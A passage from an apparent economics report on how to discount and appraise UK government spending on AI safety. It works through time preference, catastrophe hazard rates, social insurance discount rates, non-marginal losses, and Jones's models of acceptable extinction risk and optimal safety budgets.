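Much of this problem goes away if the value per life rises with income. At 5% growth, that value would be 2.7 times higher by year 20, bringing the ratio back up to 1.63, slightly above the 1.51 it reaches at 1.5% growth. Faster growth makes a future pound less valuable, but it also makes people willing to pay more to stay alive, and the two effects roughly cancel. An appraisal that included only the first effect would be biased against AI safety in the future where AI had advanced most.

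### The dispute over pure time preference

Pure time preference is harder to debate with data than growth forecasts are, because it is a judgement about how much one generation should care about another. At a rate of 0.5% a year, wellbeing 100 years from now gets 61% of the weight of wellbeing today, and wellbeing 500 years from now gets 8%.

Ramsey himself thought any such discount was "ethically indefensible". On this view, a person's date of birth is no better a reason for ignoring their suffering than their place of birth. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government came close to this position by using a rate of 0.1%, which he justified only by the chance that humanity might not survive. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% in his climate models of the same period, choosing his inputs to match observed market returns. A person living 100 years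 from now has 90% of the weight of someone today at Stern's rate and 23% at Nordhaus's.

People's impatience in their own lives doesn't imply that they may discount somebody else's life. Those who favour a positive rate often argue that a democratic government should respect this impatience, but someone who would rather have a holiday this year than next is making a choice about their own life.

A more serious objection, associated with the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that perfect impartiality requires people alive today to sacrifice too much. There may be a great many future people, and money invested for them keeps growing. In a simple model where savings earn a constant return forever, a society with no pure time preference and the review's *μ* of 1.25 should save 80% of its income. No society would save that much, and it is hard to believe that morality requires it.

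That argument does little to defend the Treasury's 0.5%, because under the same model, with a return of 3%, society should still save 67% of its income. Bringing the figure close to real saving rates takes a far higher rate of time preference, a much higher *μ*, or a less crude model. People may also be entitled to give some priority to themselves and their children. That is a reason to limit what the present must sacrifice, but not obviously a reason to give people's welfare 0.5% less weight for each year further in the future.

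Without trying to settle the ethics, Freeman and Groom note that some accounts of welfare require a pure time preference rate of zero, that there is little good evidence about what the public wants, and that expert opinion supports leaving the rate at 0.5%. The choice makes little difference for the illustrative programme. Setting the rate to zero raises the benefit-cost ratio from 1.12 to 1.20 if the catastrophe comes in year 20, and from 0.25 to 0.35 if it comes in year 80.

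Their advice on presentation is more contentious. Under the guidance they reviewed, officials appraising very long-term projects calculated the result twice, with pure time preference at 0.5% and at zero. Freeman and Groom recommend dropping this test and every other sensitivity test on the discount rate. They argue that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, so there should be one rate for each combination of timing and risk. For projects that affect later generations, officials would instead show ministers the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year and discuss fairness separately.

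The advice has clear advantages. A department allowed to choose between discount rates will tend to pick the one that helps its project, and a minister shown two benefit-cost ratios has no guidance on which to believe. The declining schedule also already accounts for uncertainty about growth, so testing that uncertainty again could count it twice.

But using a single rate makes a moral choice look like a technical result, and the yearly figures only partly correct this. For the illustrative programme, they would show £100 million spent in each of ten years and £1,725 million of benefits in year 20. A minister could see from them that people in 20 years' time get the benefit, but not whether a different view of what people today owe them would change the decision. For a programme near break-even, a break-even discount rate would show this in one line without letting the department pick its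 own rate. Here the break-even rate is 3.8%, which the minister can compare with the official 3%.

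## Disaster risk in the discount rate

The old British discount rate included one percentage point, written *L*, to allow for the risk of catastrophe. Officials appraising a programme to prevent a catastrophe therefore had to discount its benefits more heavily because a catastrophe might happen.

### What the 1% contained

According to Freeman and Groom, the old guidance treated *L* as a mixture of existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence, and gave no figure for any of them. The February 2026 edition of HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gave the example of natural disasters with no direct connection to the appraisal, and included a small premium for systemic risk.

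Including existential risk in the discount rate makes sense for a bridge. If society ends in year 30, nobody will cross the bridge in year 31, and the bridge doesn't affect whether society ends. An AI safety programme is different because its purpose is to reduce that risk.

Individual mortality is harder to defend as a reason for discounting. A 70-year-old may prefer a benefit now because they may not live to enjoy it later, but a government acts for a population in which new people are always being born. Freeman and Groom recommend leaving individual mortality out of the discount rate.

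The risk of obsolescence varies too much between projects for a single figure to cover it. A sea wall will probably still work in ten years, while a test designed for today's AI models may be useless in two. If a testing method has a 20% chance of going out of date each year, it has an 11% chance of still being useful after ten years. An allowance of 1% a year would put that chance at 90%. Freeman and Groom want officials to account for obsolescence when they estimate a project's benefits, which would make some AI safety work look less worthwhile than it did under the old rate.

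*L* mattered most in health appraisals, where it made up two-thirds of the discount rate. The special 1.5% rate for health left out the wealth effect, so it consisted of 0.5% for pure time preference and 1% for *L*, which was an allowance for a mixture of risks that the guidance never separated.

### How a hazard acts like a discount rate

Suppose society faces the same small chance of ending every year. This chance is a hazard rate, written *h* here. A benefit in year *t* is worth something only if society lasts that long:

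> Chance that society lasts t years = e^(−ht)
>
> Weight of a pound in year t if society lasts = e^(−(δ + μg)t)
>
> Expected weight = e^(−(δ + μg + h)t)

The hazard is added to the discount rate. This is the argument behind the Stern Review's 0.1%, a tenth of the Green Book's *L*. The table shows what different hazards imply. It converts the forecasts of the two groups in the adversarial debate about AI into yearly figures by spreading the risk evenly up to 2100.

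| Yearly hazard | Basis | Chance of the end within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Old *L*, if all of it were existential risk | 18% | 63% |
| 0.3% | Concerned group, AI only | 6% | 26% |
| 0.1% | Stern Review | 2% | 10% |
| 0.0016% | Sceptics, AI only | 0.03% | 0.2% |

Few people would put the chance that society ends this century at 63%, so existential risk can only have been part of *L*. Replacing *L* with Stern's 0.1% would have lowered the discount rate to 2.6% and raised the illustrative programme's ratio from 1.04 to 1.19.

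Adding a hazard rate to the discount rate, even an accurate one, can count the same risk twice in an appraisal of AI safety. A forecaster who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe in year 20 should already have allowed for the possibility that something else destroys society before then, and the hazard rate allows for it again.

Treating the hazard as fixed also leaves out what a successful programme achieves. If the programme makes extinction less likely, every later year becomes more likely to happen, and the programme should get credit for those years. One way to see how much is to measure the future in years of the country's wellbeing, assuming that every year is equally good. The wealth effect then drops out, because it applies to pounds and not to wellbeing. Let *d* be the hazard plus any pure time preference:

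> Value of the whole future = 1 ÷ d years of wellbeing
>
> Gain from cutting this year's chance of extinction by p = p ÷ d

At Stern's discount rate of 0.1%, the future is worth 1,000 years of present wellbeing, so cutting this year's chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 is worth about 37 days of the whole country's wellbeing. At the old Green Book's rate of 1.5%, the future is worth 67 years, and the same cut is worth about two and a half days. By comparison, the illustrative programme's £1 billion is less than three hours of Britain's national income.

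Those gains come from a reduction that lasts one year. If a programme permanently lowered the annual hazard from 0.1% to 0.09%, society's expected future would lengthen from 1,000 years to 1,111. The value of safety research therefore depends heavily on whether it removes a danger permanently or only delays it.

Adding these gains to the value of the lives saved would count some of them twice. The £2.5 million for each resident already covers that person's remaining years, so only the gains to people not yet born would be new, and official appraisal does not normally count those. The illustrative catastrophe also leaves nine-tenths of the population alive, so preventing it would produce much smaller gains of this kind than preventing extinction.

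### Disasters that people survive

The chance of extinction raises the discount rate because there may be nobody left to receive the benefit. But the risk of a disaster that leaves survivors lowers the rate, since the survivors would be poorer and an extra pound would be worth more to them. A society facing this risk therefore has a reason to save more for the future.

This is why Freeman and Groom adjust the risk-free rate by half a percentage point for disaster risk. The risk-free rate applies to benefits that will arrive whatever happens to the economy.

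An invented example shows how a rare event can have this effect. Suppose there is a 0.36% chance each year (about 1 in 280) that everyone's consumption halves. With Freeman and Groom's *μ* of 1.25, halving people's consumption makes an extra pound worth 2^1.25, or about 2.38, times as much to them.

> Average weight of a safe pound = (0.9964 × 1) + (0.0036 × 2.38) ≈ 1.005

The possibility of disaster raises the present value of a safe future pound by 0.5% for each year until it is received, which lowers the discount rate by 0.5 percentage points. A 1% yearly chance of a 28% fall in consumption would have almost the same effect.

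A disaster with a yearly chance of 0.36% has a 70% chance of not happening in a given century. An economist who estimated the discount rate from a typical series of growth figures could easily miss the risk. The size of the adjustment for disaster risk is uncertain for the same reason.

### Benefits that follow the economy

The benefits of most public projects vary with the state of the economy. A new railway carries fewer commuters in a depression, so its benefits are smallest when people are poorest and would value them most. Freeman and Groom keep *L* at 1% but treat it as a premium for this systematic risk.

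The Arrow-Lind theorem had supported leaving project risk out of public appraisals, because a government shares each project's risk among millions of taxpayers and each bears almost none of it. Freeman and Groom think the latest evidence makes this hard to accept. Sharing risk works well when a single bridge fails, but offers little protection when many projects do badly at once because the whole country has become poorer.

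Economists disagree about how large the premium should be. The usual welfare model bases it on how closely a project's benefits follow national consumption, and gives a very low figure. Freeman and Groom report that allowing for rare disasters raises the figure to between 0.3% and 0.5%. They also derive a higher estimate of 1.9% from financial markets, starting with the extra return of about 5% that investors expect from British shares. They reduce that return because the average public project is less than half as exposed to the economy, and because a government can bear risk more cheaply than a private investor.

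The premium can also be negative. Households buy fire insurance even though they expect to pay in more than they get back, because the money comes when they have lost their home. The table applies this logic to three invented projects, using the 0.36% yearly chance that consumption halves.

| Project | Benefit in an ordinary year | Benefit if consumption halves | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the economy | £100 | £100 | 0% |
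| Follows the economy | £100 | £50 | About 0.25% |
| Protects against disaster | £100 | £200 | About −0.5% |

### The proposed rate for social insurance projects

Freeman and Groom call a protective public programme a social insurance project, meaning that its benefits are greatest when society suffers a severe shock. They recommend a risk premium of −0.5% for such projects, which gives a discount rate of 1.5% for the first 30 years. The rate then falls to 1% for years 31 to 75 and 0.75% for years 76 to 125.

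A department could use this rate only if it persuaded the Treasury that its project had "significant social insurance properties". Freeman and Groom would also let departments argue for a premium tailored to a project, but only with evidence on how the project's benefits move with the economy. They found little good British evidence of this kind. Some other countries publish detailed schedules of project risk, but Freeman and Groom understand that few departments there use them consistently, even when this would lower their discount rate.

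The 1.5% social insurance rate may not be official policy. The University of York reports how many recommendations were accepted, but not what ministers decided about this rate. The Treasury has issued a formal response, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). Unless officials find the rate there or in the revised discounting guidance, they should treat it as a recommendation from two independent economists and appraise AI safety programmes at 3%.

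If the Treasury allowed the lower rate, the illustrative programme's benefits would have a present value of £1,281 million and its costs £922 million, giving a benefit-cost ratio of 1.39. The table compares the two schedules for a catastrophe at different dates. The programme again spends its £1 billion over five years if the catastrophe would come in year 5, and over ten years otherwise.

| Date of catastrophe | Standard schedule, from 3% | Social insurance schedule, from 1.5% |
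|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| Year 20 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Year 80 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

These ratios use the lower discount rate for costs too, because Freeman and Groom apply a single rate to a project's net benefits. That is questionable, because the government pays the £100 million a year whether or not a disaster happens. If costs were discounted at the 2% risk-free rate and benefits at 1.5%, the ratio for year 20 would be 1.43.

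A lower yearly discount rate also doesn't suit insurance well, because its effect depends on how far away the benefit is. Compared with the risk-free rate, it raises the value of a benefit in year 5 by about 2.5%, and of one in year 20 by 10%. But if a disaster halves people's consumption, a pound is worth 2.38 times as much to them whether the disaster comes in year 5 or year 20. The lower rate therefore adds least to the estimated value of programmes against the nearest dangers, which is a problem for anyone who expects advanced AI soon.

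Freeman and Groom point out that analysts can in principle adjust the benefits for risk instead of the discount rate, which would be more accurate for a single disaster. Analysts would discount at 2% and give extra weight to benefits that reach people when they are poor.

### Does AI safety qualify?

Freeman and Groom's main examples are pandemic preparedness and measures to prevent the largest terrorist attacks. They also mention investments that protect society in war. Their summary does not mention AI, so anyone arguing for or against including it has to extend their reasoning.

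Some of what governments call AI safety spending would deliver little in most years, which is how Freeman and Groom describe social insurance. Britain's biosecurity initiative, which includes a laboratory for detecting biological threats, is close to pandemic preparedness. A team that restored hospitals and payment systems after an AI-assisted cyber attack would also do most of its good when the country was in trouble.

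Testing and alignment research plausibly qualify too. They aim to prevent a catastrophe, whereas ordinary insurance pays out afterwards, but Freeman and Groom's definition covers both, since it includes counter-terrorism measures meant to avert an attack. If an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of the population and wreck the economy, a programme to prevent it protects against a severe shock in the ordinary sense.

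AI may, however, make people rich before it harms them. The systems most able to cause a catastrophe may also contribute the most to growth. If consumption per person grew by 5% a year instead of 1.5%, people in year 20 would be about twice as rich as the review's forecast implies. A pound of benefit would then be worth 0.42 times as much as at the forecast income. If the catastrophe is most likely in that future, the programme's benefits arrive when people are richer, so its risk premium should be positive.

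This objection is an inference from the Ramsey rule, and it applies beyond AI. Freeman and Groom say climate economics has a strong history of using the insurance argument. But fast growth can raise both emissions and incomes, so some of the worst climate damage could also fall on a society much wealthier than today's.

The objection is weaker for lives than for money, because the value per life also rises and falls with income. The next table discounts the illustrative programme at the 2% risk-free rate, then weights its benefit by how rich people are when the benefit arrives. The value per life stays at £2.5 million in the third column and varies in proportion to income in the last.

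| Income when the benefit arrives | Weight on a pound | Ratio, fixed value per life | Ratio, value per life follows income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the forecast | 2.38 | 3.07 | 1.54 |
| As forecast | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Twice the forecast | 0.42 | 0.54 | 1.09 |

Freeman and Groom's treatment of health suggests using the last column. There the programme passes in every row, and whether AI safety counts as insurance changes the ratio much less than it does with a fixed value. That question matters far more for a programme that protects factories or bank accounts, because its benefits are sums of money.

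Which row applies depends on what the programme does. Emergency teams and stockpiles help people after a catastrophe has made their country poorer, so the top row is a reasonable guide. A test that prevents the catastrophe keeps the country from becoming poorer, so the lives it saves belong in the middle row, or in the bottom one if AI has caused a boom. Prevented economic losses still deserve some extra weight, because the people bearing them would have become poorer.

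Average income could also be misleading. AI might double national consumption while most of the gain went to the owners of a few companies, leaving the typical household little better off. An extra pound would then be worth more to most people than to someone with average consumption. Freeman and Groom ask the Treasury to consider whether to use mean or median consumption as the reference when it weights benefits by income, a choice that could determine whether a future with AI counts as rich.

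For catastrophes that most people survive, the 1.5% rate is easiest to justify for detection and response. It is harder to justify for testing and alignment research, because nobody knows whether the dangerous futures will be richer or poorer than the forecast. The standard 3% rate does not suit that research either, since its extra percentage point is meant for projects whose benefits shrink in bad times. Without evidence in either direction, the 2% risk-free rate seems the fairest choice for prevention, and it gives the illustrative programme a benefit-cost ratio of 1.29. Under the review's proposals, a department would still need the Treasury's permission to use that rate.

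The insurance argument does not apply to extinction, because it depends on there being impoverished survivors to whom an extra pound would mean a great deal. The case for preventing extinction rests on the lives saved and the future preserved, which have to be counted in the estimated benefits.

The choice between a 3% and a 1.5% discount rate is also unlikely to decide whether such spending is worthwhile. If £1 billion cut the chance of extinction in year 20 by 1 in 10,000, it would save an expected 6,900 British lives. The benefit-cost ratio would be 11 at 3% and 14 at 1.5%. If the £1 billion reduced risk only as much as Jones's curve implies, each pound would return between 1p and 2p at either rate.

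## Effects too large for marginal analysis

Discounting treats a project as marginal, meaning too small to alter incomes, prices or growth in the economy as a whole. The illustrative programme's cost is marginal, since £100 million a year is less than £1.50 per resident, but the catastrophe it guards against would not be. Losing half their consumption would harm people more than in proportion to the money lost, so the standard calculation understates the value of preventing such a loss.

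### Why present value is an approximation

For a small project, officials can ignore the fact that an extra pound matters more to poorer people, because the project leaves everyone about as rich as before. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, show what the shortcut leaves out. Let *u(c)* be the wellbeing people get from consumption *c*, *u′(c)* the extra wellbeing from one more pound, and Δ the change in consumption that a project brings:

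> u(c + Δ) = u(c) + u′(c) × Δ + error

A present-value calculation keeps the first two terms and drops the error, so it values every pound of the change the same as the first. The error grows roughly with the square of the change, and also with the elasticity (*μ* in the Ramsey rule). If *μ* is 1 and a project raises consumption by 10% for one year, the standard method overstates the gain in wellbeing by about 5%.

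For losses the error runs the other way. The UK review's elasticity of 1.25 corresponds to the wellbeing function −4c^(−0.25). Set ordinary consumption at 1, where one more unit is worth exactly 1, and suppose people lose half of it:

> Marginal valuation of the loss = 0.5
>
> True loss = 4 × (0.5^(−0.25) − 1) = 0.757
>
> True loss ÷ marginal valuation = 1.51

The gap widens quickly as the fall gets deeper.

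| Fall in consumption | Marginal valuation | True loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.107 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.757 | 1.51 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 3.11 | 3.46 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 8.65 | 8.74 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

With an elasticity of 2, the 90% fall would be ten times as bad as the marginal valuation implies.

So far, the benefits of the illustrative programme include only lives saved. Suppose the catastrophe would also halve the consumption of the 62.1 million survivors for ten years, from £25,000 a head. At marginal values, that loss is £7.8 trillion, so cutting its probability by 1 in 10,000 is worth £776 million. The correct figure is £1,175 million, on top of £1,725 million for the lives saved, because marginal valuation understates the size of the loss. Multiplying the loss by the small change in probability is still correct, since expected wellbeing rises in proportion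 to the probability of avoiding the loss.

An analyst can also overcorrect by using the weight of 2.38 that a pound carries once consumption has halved. That weight suits a small relief payment to people who are already that poor. Preventing the whole fall is worth 1.51 times its face value, because most of the pounds it saves would have gone to people who were not yet so poor. Applying 2.38 to all of them overstates the benefit by 57%.

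Dietz and Hepburn tested how much the error matters in practice. They used DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, to value a plan to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million over 200 years. With an elasticity of 0.5, discounting missed the plan's true value by about $25 trillion, or roughly 30%. With an elasticity of 1, two of the three standard calculations showed a net loss even though the plan raised wellbeing. The true gain was small, however, and the model is uncertain. They also tested a hydroelectric dam in Laos whose construction cost around 10% of national consumption. The standard method gave the right answer at ordinary elasticities, though with sizeable errors, and could give the wrong one only at elasticities between 3 and 3.75.

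### When consumption nears zero

The ratio in the table has no upper limit. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman used this fact to argue that cost-benefit analysis of climate change can fail completely, a result he called the dismal theorem.

If a government could deliver one pound to the future with certainty, the value of that pound would be the average of what it would be worth across all possible futures. At an elasticity of 1.25, a pound becomes 17.8 times as valuable each time consumption falls tenfold. The average is therefore finite only if each tenfold fall is sufficiently less likely than the one before. The table shows an invented case in which each fall is only half as likely as the one before. For comparison, futures with ordinary consumption contribute about 1 to the average.

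| Consumption left | Chance | Value of a pound | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8 | 0.018 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 316 | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 4,000 | 5,623 | 1.4 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 8,000 | 100,000 | 12.5 |

The contributions keep growing, so the average is infinite. If each tenfold fall were 100 times less likely than the one before, the contributions would shrink, and the possibility of disaster would raise the value of a safe pound by only about 2%.

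Weitzman then explained why the slow decline might be the right assumption. Economists estimate the variability of growth from a limited record, and the true variability may be greater than the record suggests. Allowing for that possibility turns a bell curve, whose extremes are very rare, into a distribution with fat tails. More data make the tails thinner but never thin enough to keep the average finite. The danger in his argument comes from ignorance about the extremes, and the same reasoning applies to AI, where there is almost no relevant record.

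Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly everything to deliver one safe pound to the future. Weitzman did not recommend this. He set a minimum level of consumption and proved that the value of the safe pound grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero. He concluded that, in practice, an appraisal's result may depend mostly on how bad the analyst allows the worst case to be.

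Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if both the tails are fat enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition conflicts with how people behave, since they cross roads and take risky jobs for modest rewards, which would make no sense if losing everything were infinitely bad. Giving the wellbeing function a lowest possible value (bounded utility) removes the infinity.

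A finite value of life provides such a limit. At £2.5 million for 40 remaining years, a year of life is worth £62,500, or 2.5 times annual consumption of £25,000. In the first table, the loss from a 90% fall in consumption is 3.11 times annual consumption, which would make a year on £2,500 worse than no life. But billions of people have lived on less and wanted to go on living. An analyst who accepts £2.5 million per life should therefore cap each person's loss at that amount. With this cap, the death of everyone in Britain would cost £172.5 trillion, and reducing its probability by 1 in 10,000 would be worth £17.25 billion.

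The case for thinner tails is harder to settle because nobody can observe how often economies lose 99.9% of their consumption. There may be physical limits on how far output can fall while anyone survives, but an analyst has to assume what they are.

The economists John Horowitz and Andreas Lange also objected that the infinite marginal value applies only to the first small amount of guaranteed consumption. If a government guaranteed everyone in the future £1,000 a year, nobody could fall below that level, and the value of the next pound would be finite. On this view, the theorem shows what happens when an analyst applies the value of the first pound to a policy that would transfer many.

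These replies refute the claim that society should pay without limit, but Weitzman's warning about the worst case still holds. In the hypothetical example, disaster scenarios add 0.18 to the value of a safe pound if consumption cannot fall below 1% of normal, but 14 if it can fall to 0.01%. An AI safety appraisal that includes such scenarios should state the lowest level of consumption it assumes and show the result under a different one.

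### Several catastrophes at once

Governments also have to guard against pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that even when policies against several large dangers each pass a cost-benefit test alone, it may not be worth adopting all of them.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless somebody prevents them. Each would halve consumption. Preventing either costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date, and the elasticity is 2. Society would pay up to 40% to prevent one of them, so each policy passes. But welfare depends on how many it prevents:

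> Prevent neither: −(1 + 1 ÷ 0.25) = −5.00
>
> Prevent one: −(1 + 1 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 0.65 = −4.62
>
> Prevent both: −(1 + 1) ÷ 0.65² = −4.73

The least negative number is best, so society should prevent exactly one of the two dangers. Paying for the first policy leaves people poorer, so a second sacrifice of 35% hurts them more. Society would pay at most 60% to eliminate both dangers, which is less than twice 40%.

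However, each catastrophe also makes preventing the other more valuable. Society would pay 40% to prevent one when both threaten, but 33% if it were the only threat. A second danger makes people poorer on average in the future, so protecting what they will have is worth more. An appraisal of AI risk that ignores pandemics and climate change therefore understates the benefit of AI safety, and also overlooks that these risks compete for the same money.

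Martin and Pindyck turn this into a general rule. Let *w* be the largest share of consumption society would give up for good to remove a danger, and *τ* the share that removing it actually costs. For an elasticity *η* above 1, they define:

> Benefit B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1
>
> Cost K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1
>
> Best set of policies: the one with the highest (1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s)

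When policies are combined, their benefits add but their costs multiply. Once society has decided to remove one danger, a second policy is therefore worth adding only if its ratio of B to K exceeds 1 plus the first policy's B. Suppose society would give up 60% of consumption to remove the first danger and 20% to remove the second, the second policy costs 10% of consumption, and the elasticity is 3. The second policy's ratio is about 2.4, but it would have to exceed 6.25, so society should not adopt the second policy.

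Tackling the most serious danger first can also be a mistake. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, averting the first is the best single policy, but the best combination is to avert only the other two.

Whether this matters for AI depends on the scale of spending. Suppose that AI, pandemics and climate change each called for a programme worth 10% of consumption and costing 9%. At an elasticity of 2, it would be best to fund any two of the three. If each were worth 0.10% and cost 0.09%, all three would be worth funding. AISI's budget is far below even the smaller figure, so at present this effect gives a government no reason to choose between AI testing and pandemic preparedness. The ordinary rule works when policies are small and few, though Martin and Pindyck warn that many small policies can add up. If society faced a long list of dangers, each worth 2% of consumption to remove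 and costing 1.5%, it should remove only 17 of them at the same elasticity.

Their model measures catastrophes as lost consumption rather than deaths. It also assumes that paying for one policy makes paying for the next more painful. That would be less true if the government diverted the money from wasteful projects.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, which came before his work on safety spending, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk society should accept from AI in return for faster growth. Both the benefit and the harm are too large for marginal analysis, because consumption might rise many times over and everyone might die.

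In the first of two models, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption stays at the new level forever.

> Consumption after T years of use = c₀ × e^(gT)
>
> Chance of survival = e^(−δT)
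>
> Keep going while δ × v(c) is less than g

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v(c)* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, *v(c)* is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a head. It rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra goods. Society should stop when *v(c)* reaches *g* ÷ *δ*, which is 10 here. How soon that happens depends on the elasticity. The row for 1.25 applies Jones's formula to the UK review's value.

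| Elasticity | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 3.8-fold | 13.5 | 13% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI in any row, because *g* ÷ *δ* falls to 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

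The value of life matters almost as much as the elasticity. By this logic, a government that places a lower value on its citizens' lives will accept more risk to them in exchange for growth. Britain's £2.5 million per life implies a *v(c)* of about 2.5. With that value and an elasticity of 1.25, the acceptable risk at 1% a year rises from 13% to 26%.

The second model treats the risk as a single event when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, growth rises to 10%, or consumption becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. AI might also halve the death rate. Welfare adds up the discounted wellbeing of everyone alive:

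> U(g, m) = N₀ū ÷ (r + m) + [N₀c₀^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ)] × 1 ÷ (r + m + (γ − 1)g)
>
> Highest acceptable risk = 1 − U(without AI) ÷ U(with AI)

*N₀* is the starting population, *c₀* starting consumption, *m* the death rate, *γ* the elasticity and *r* the discount rate on wellbeing minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1%. The constant *ū* makes a year of life worth six times consumption. When *γ* is above 1, *ū* is also the most wellbeing anyone can have in a year, however rich they become. The table again adds a row for an elasticity of 1.25.

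| Elasticity | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 40% | 32% | 49% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At an elasticity of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because comfortable people get only a limited benefit from more goods. Longer lives justify much more risk, because a higher elasticity raises the value of added years as well as the loss from death. In the model, an AI that halved the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

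Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate and AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls because more is at stake. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because the model counts the extra years of many future people. This result seems more like a reason to doubt the welfare function than to take the gamble. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones notes that many people would disagree.

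Both tables compare using AI now with never using it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* allows for a pause to work on safety and for growth from sources other than AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. If society can get most of the benefit later at a lower risk, the acceptable risk today is smaller than either table suggests.

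Other assumptions lead to far more caution. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses an elasticity of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year, and concludes that society should develop transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Jones's second formula gives about 15% with the same three numbers. Most of the gap must therefore come from another difference between the models, probably in how much worse extinction is than ordinary life.

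These models imply that an appraisal of a safety programme can omit part of the benefit if it counts only disasters avoided. If the risk is 25% and the acceptable level is 17%, society should leave the technology unused. Safety work that cut the risk to 10% would make the technology worth using, and the programme's benefit would then include some of the growth as well as the lives.

### The best share of GDP

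In his second paper, Jones takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

Society has income *y* over a period of ten years, spends *x* of it on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, AI may kill everyone. Jones chooses the spending that maximises:

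> u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV
>
> where δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

*V* is the wellbeing people can expect in the rest of their lives and *β* discounts it. The risk starts at *δ₀*, and spending can remove at most a fraction *φ* of it, at a speed set by *α*. At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as it would have done in consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this means:

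> s ÷ (1 − s) = responsiveness of the risk × risk × value of life in years of consumption
>
> = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

A responsiveness of 0.01 means that 1% more spending removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. With this figure, which Jones considers cautious, the rough calculation supports spending about 1.8% of GDP each year. His full baseline, in which spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, gives the 15.8% of GDP discussed under break-even analysis.

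Both results appear to share the flaw described there, comparing one year of cost with the benefit of ten years of spending. The value of life is 180 times one year's consumption, but only 18 times ten years' consumption. Correcting for this cuts the rough estimate from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%. In the full model, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The table gives the best share of GDP to spend each year at three levels of effectiveness.

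| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP removes | Jones, 1% risk | Corrected, 1% risk | Corrected, 5% risk | Corrected, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0% | 8.8% | 12.5% |

More effective spending does not always call for a bigger budget. Raising effectiveness from 50% to 80% lowers Jones's best budget because less spending is needed to remove most of the removable risk. At low effectiveness, the best budget drops abruptly to zero. Under a corrected version of Jones's simple test for this, spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. With a 1% risk, this means that spending a year's GDP would have to remove more than about 81% of the removable risk.

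Jones's other variations affect how much to spend more than whether to spend. Including one future generation, as large as today's population and with twice as much to lose per person, nearly doubles the baseline, to 29.5% of GDP. Raising the maximum risk from 2% to 10% increases the average across his simulations from 8.1% to 20.7%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best share falls to 5.9%. All these figures are uncorrected. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the published chapter, still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios it considers.

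The zeros in the table follow from the curve Jones chose, on which the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth, so they do not show that today's budgets are wasteful. If the responsiveness in the rough calculation instead stays at 0.01 at every level of spending, each doubling of the budget removes about 0.7% of the remaining risk, whether from $10 million to $20 million or from $10 billion to $20 billion. Early money is then extremely productive. On that assumption, even the corrected 0.18% comes to about $50 billion a year for the United States, thousands of times CAISI's budget.

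The two curves differ most for small sums, which are what governments are deciding on. Evidence on what the next £100 million would buy is therefore more useful for setting AISI's budget than another estimate of the best share of GDP to spend.

### Transformational change and explicit welfare analysis

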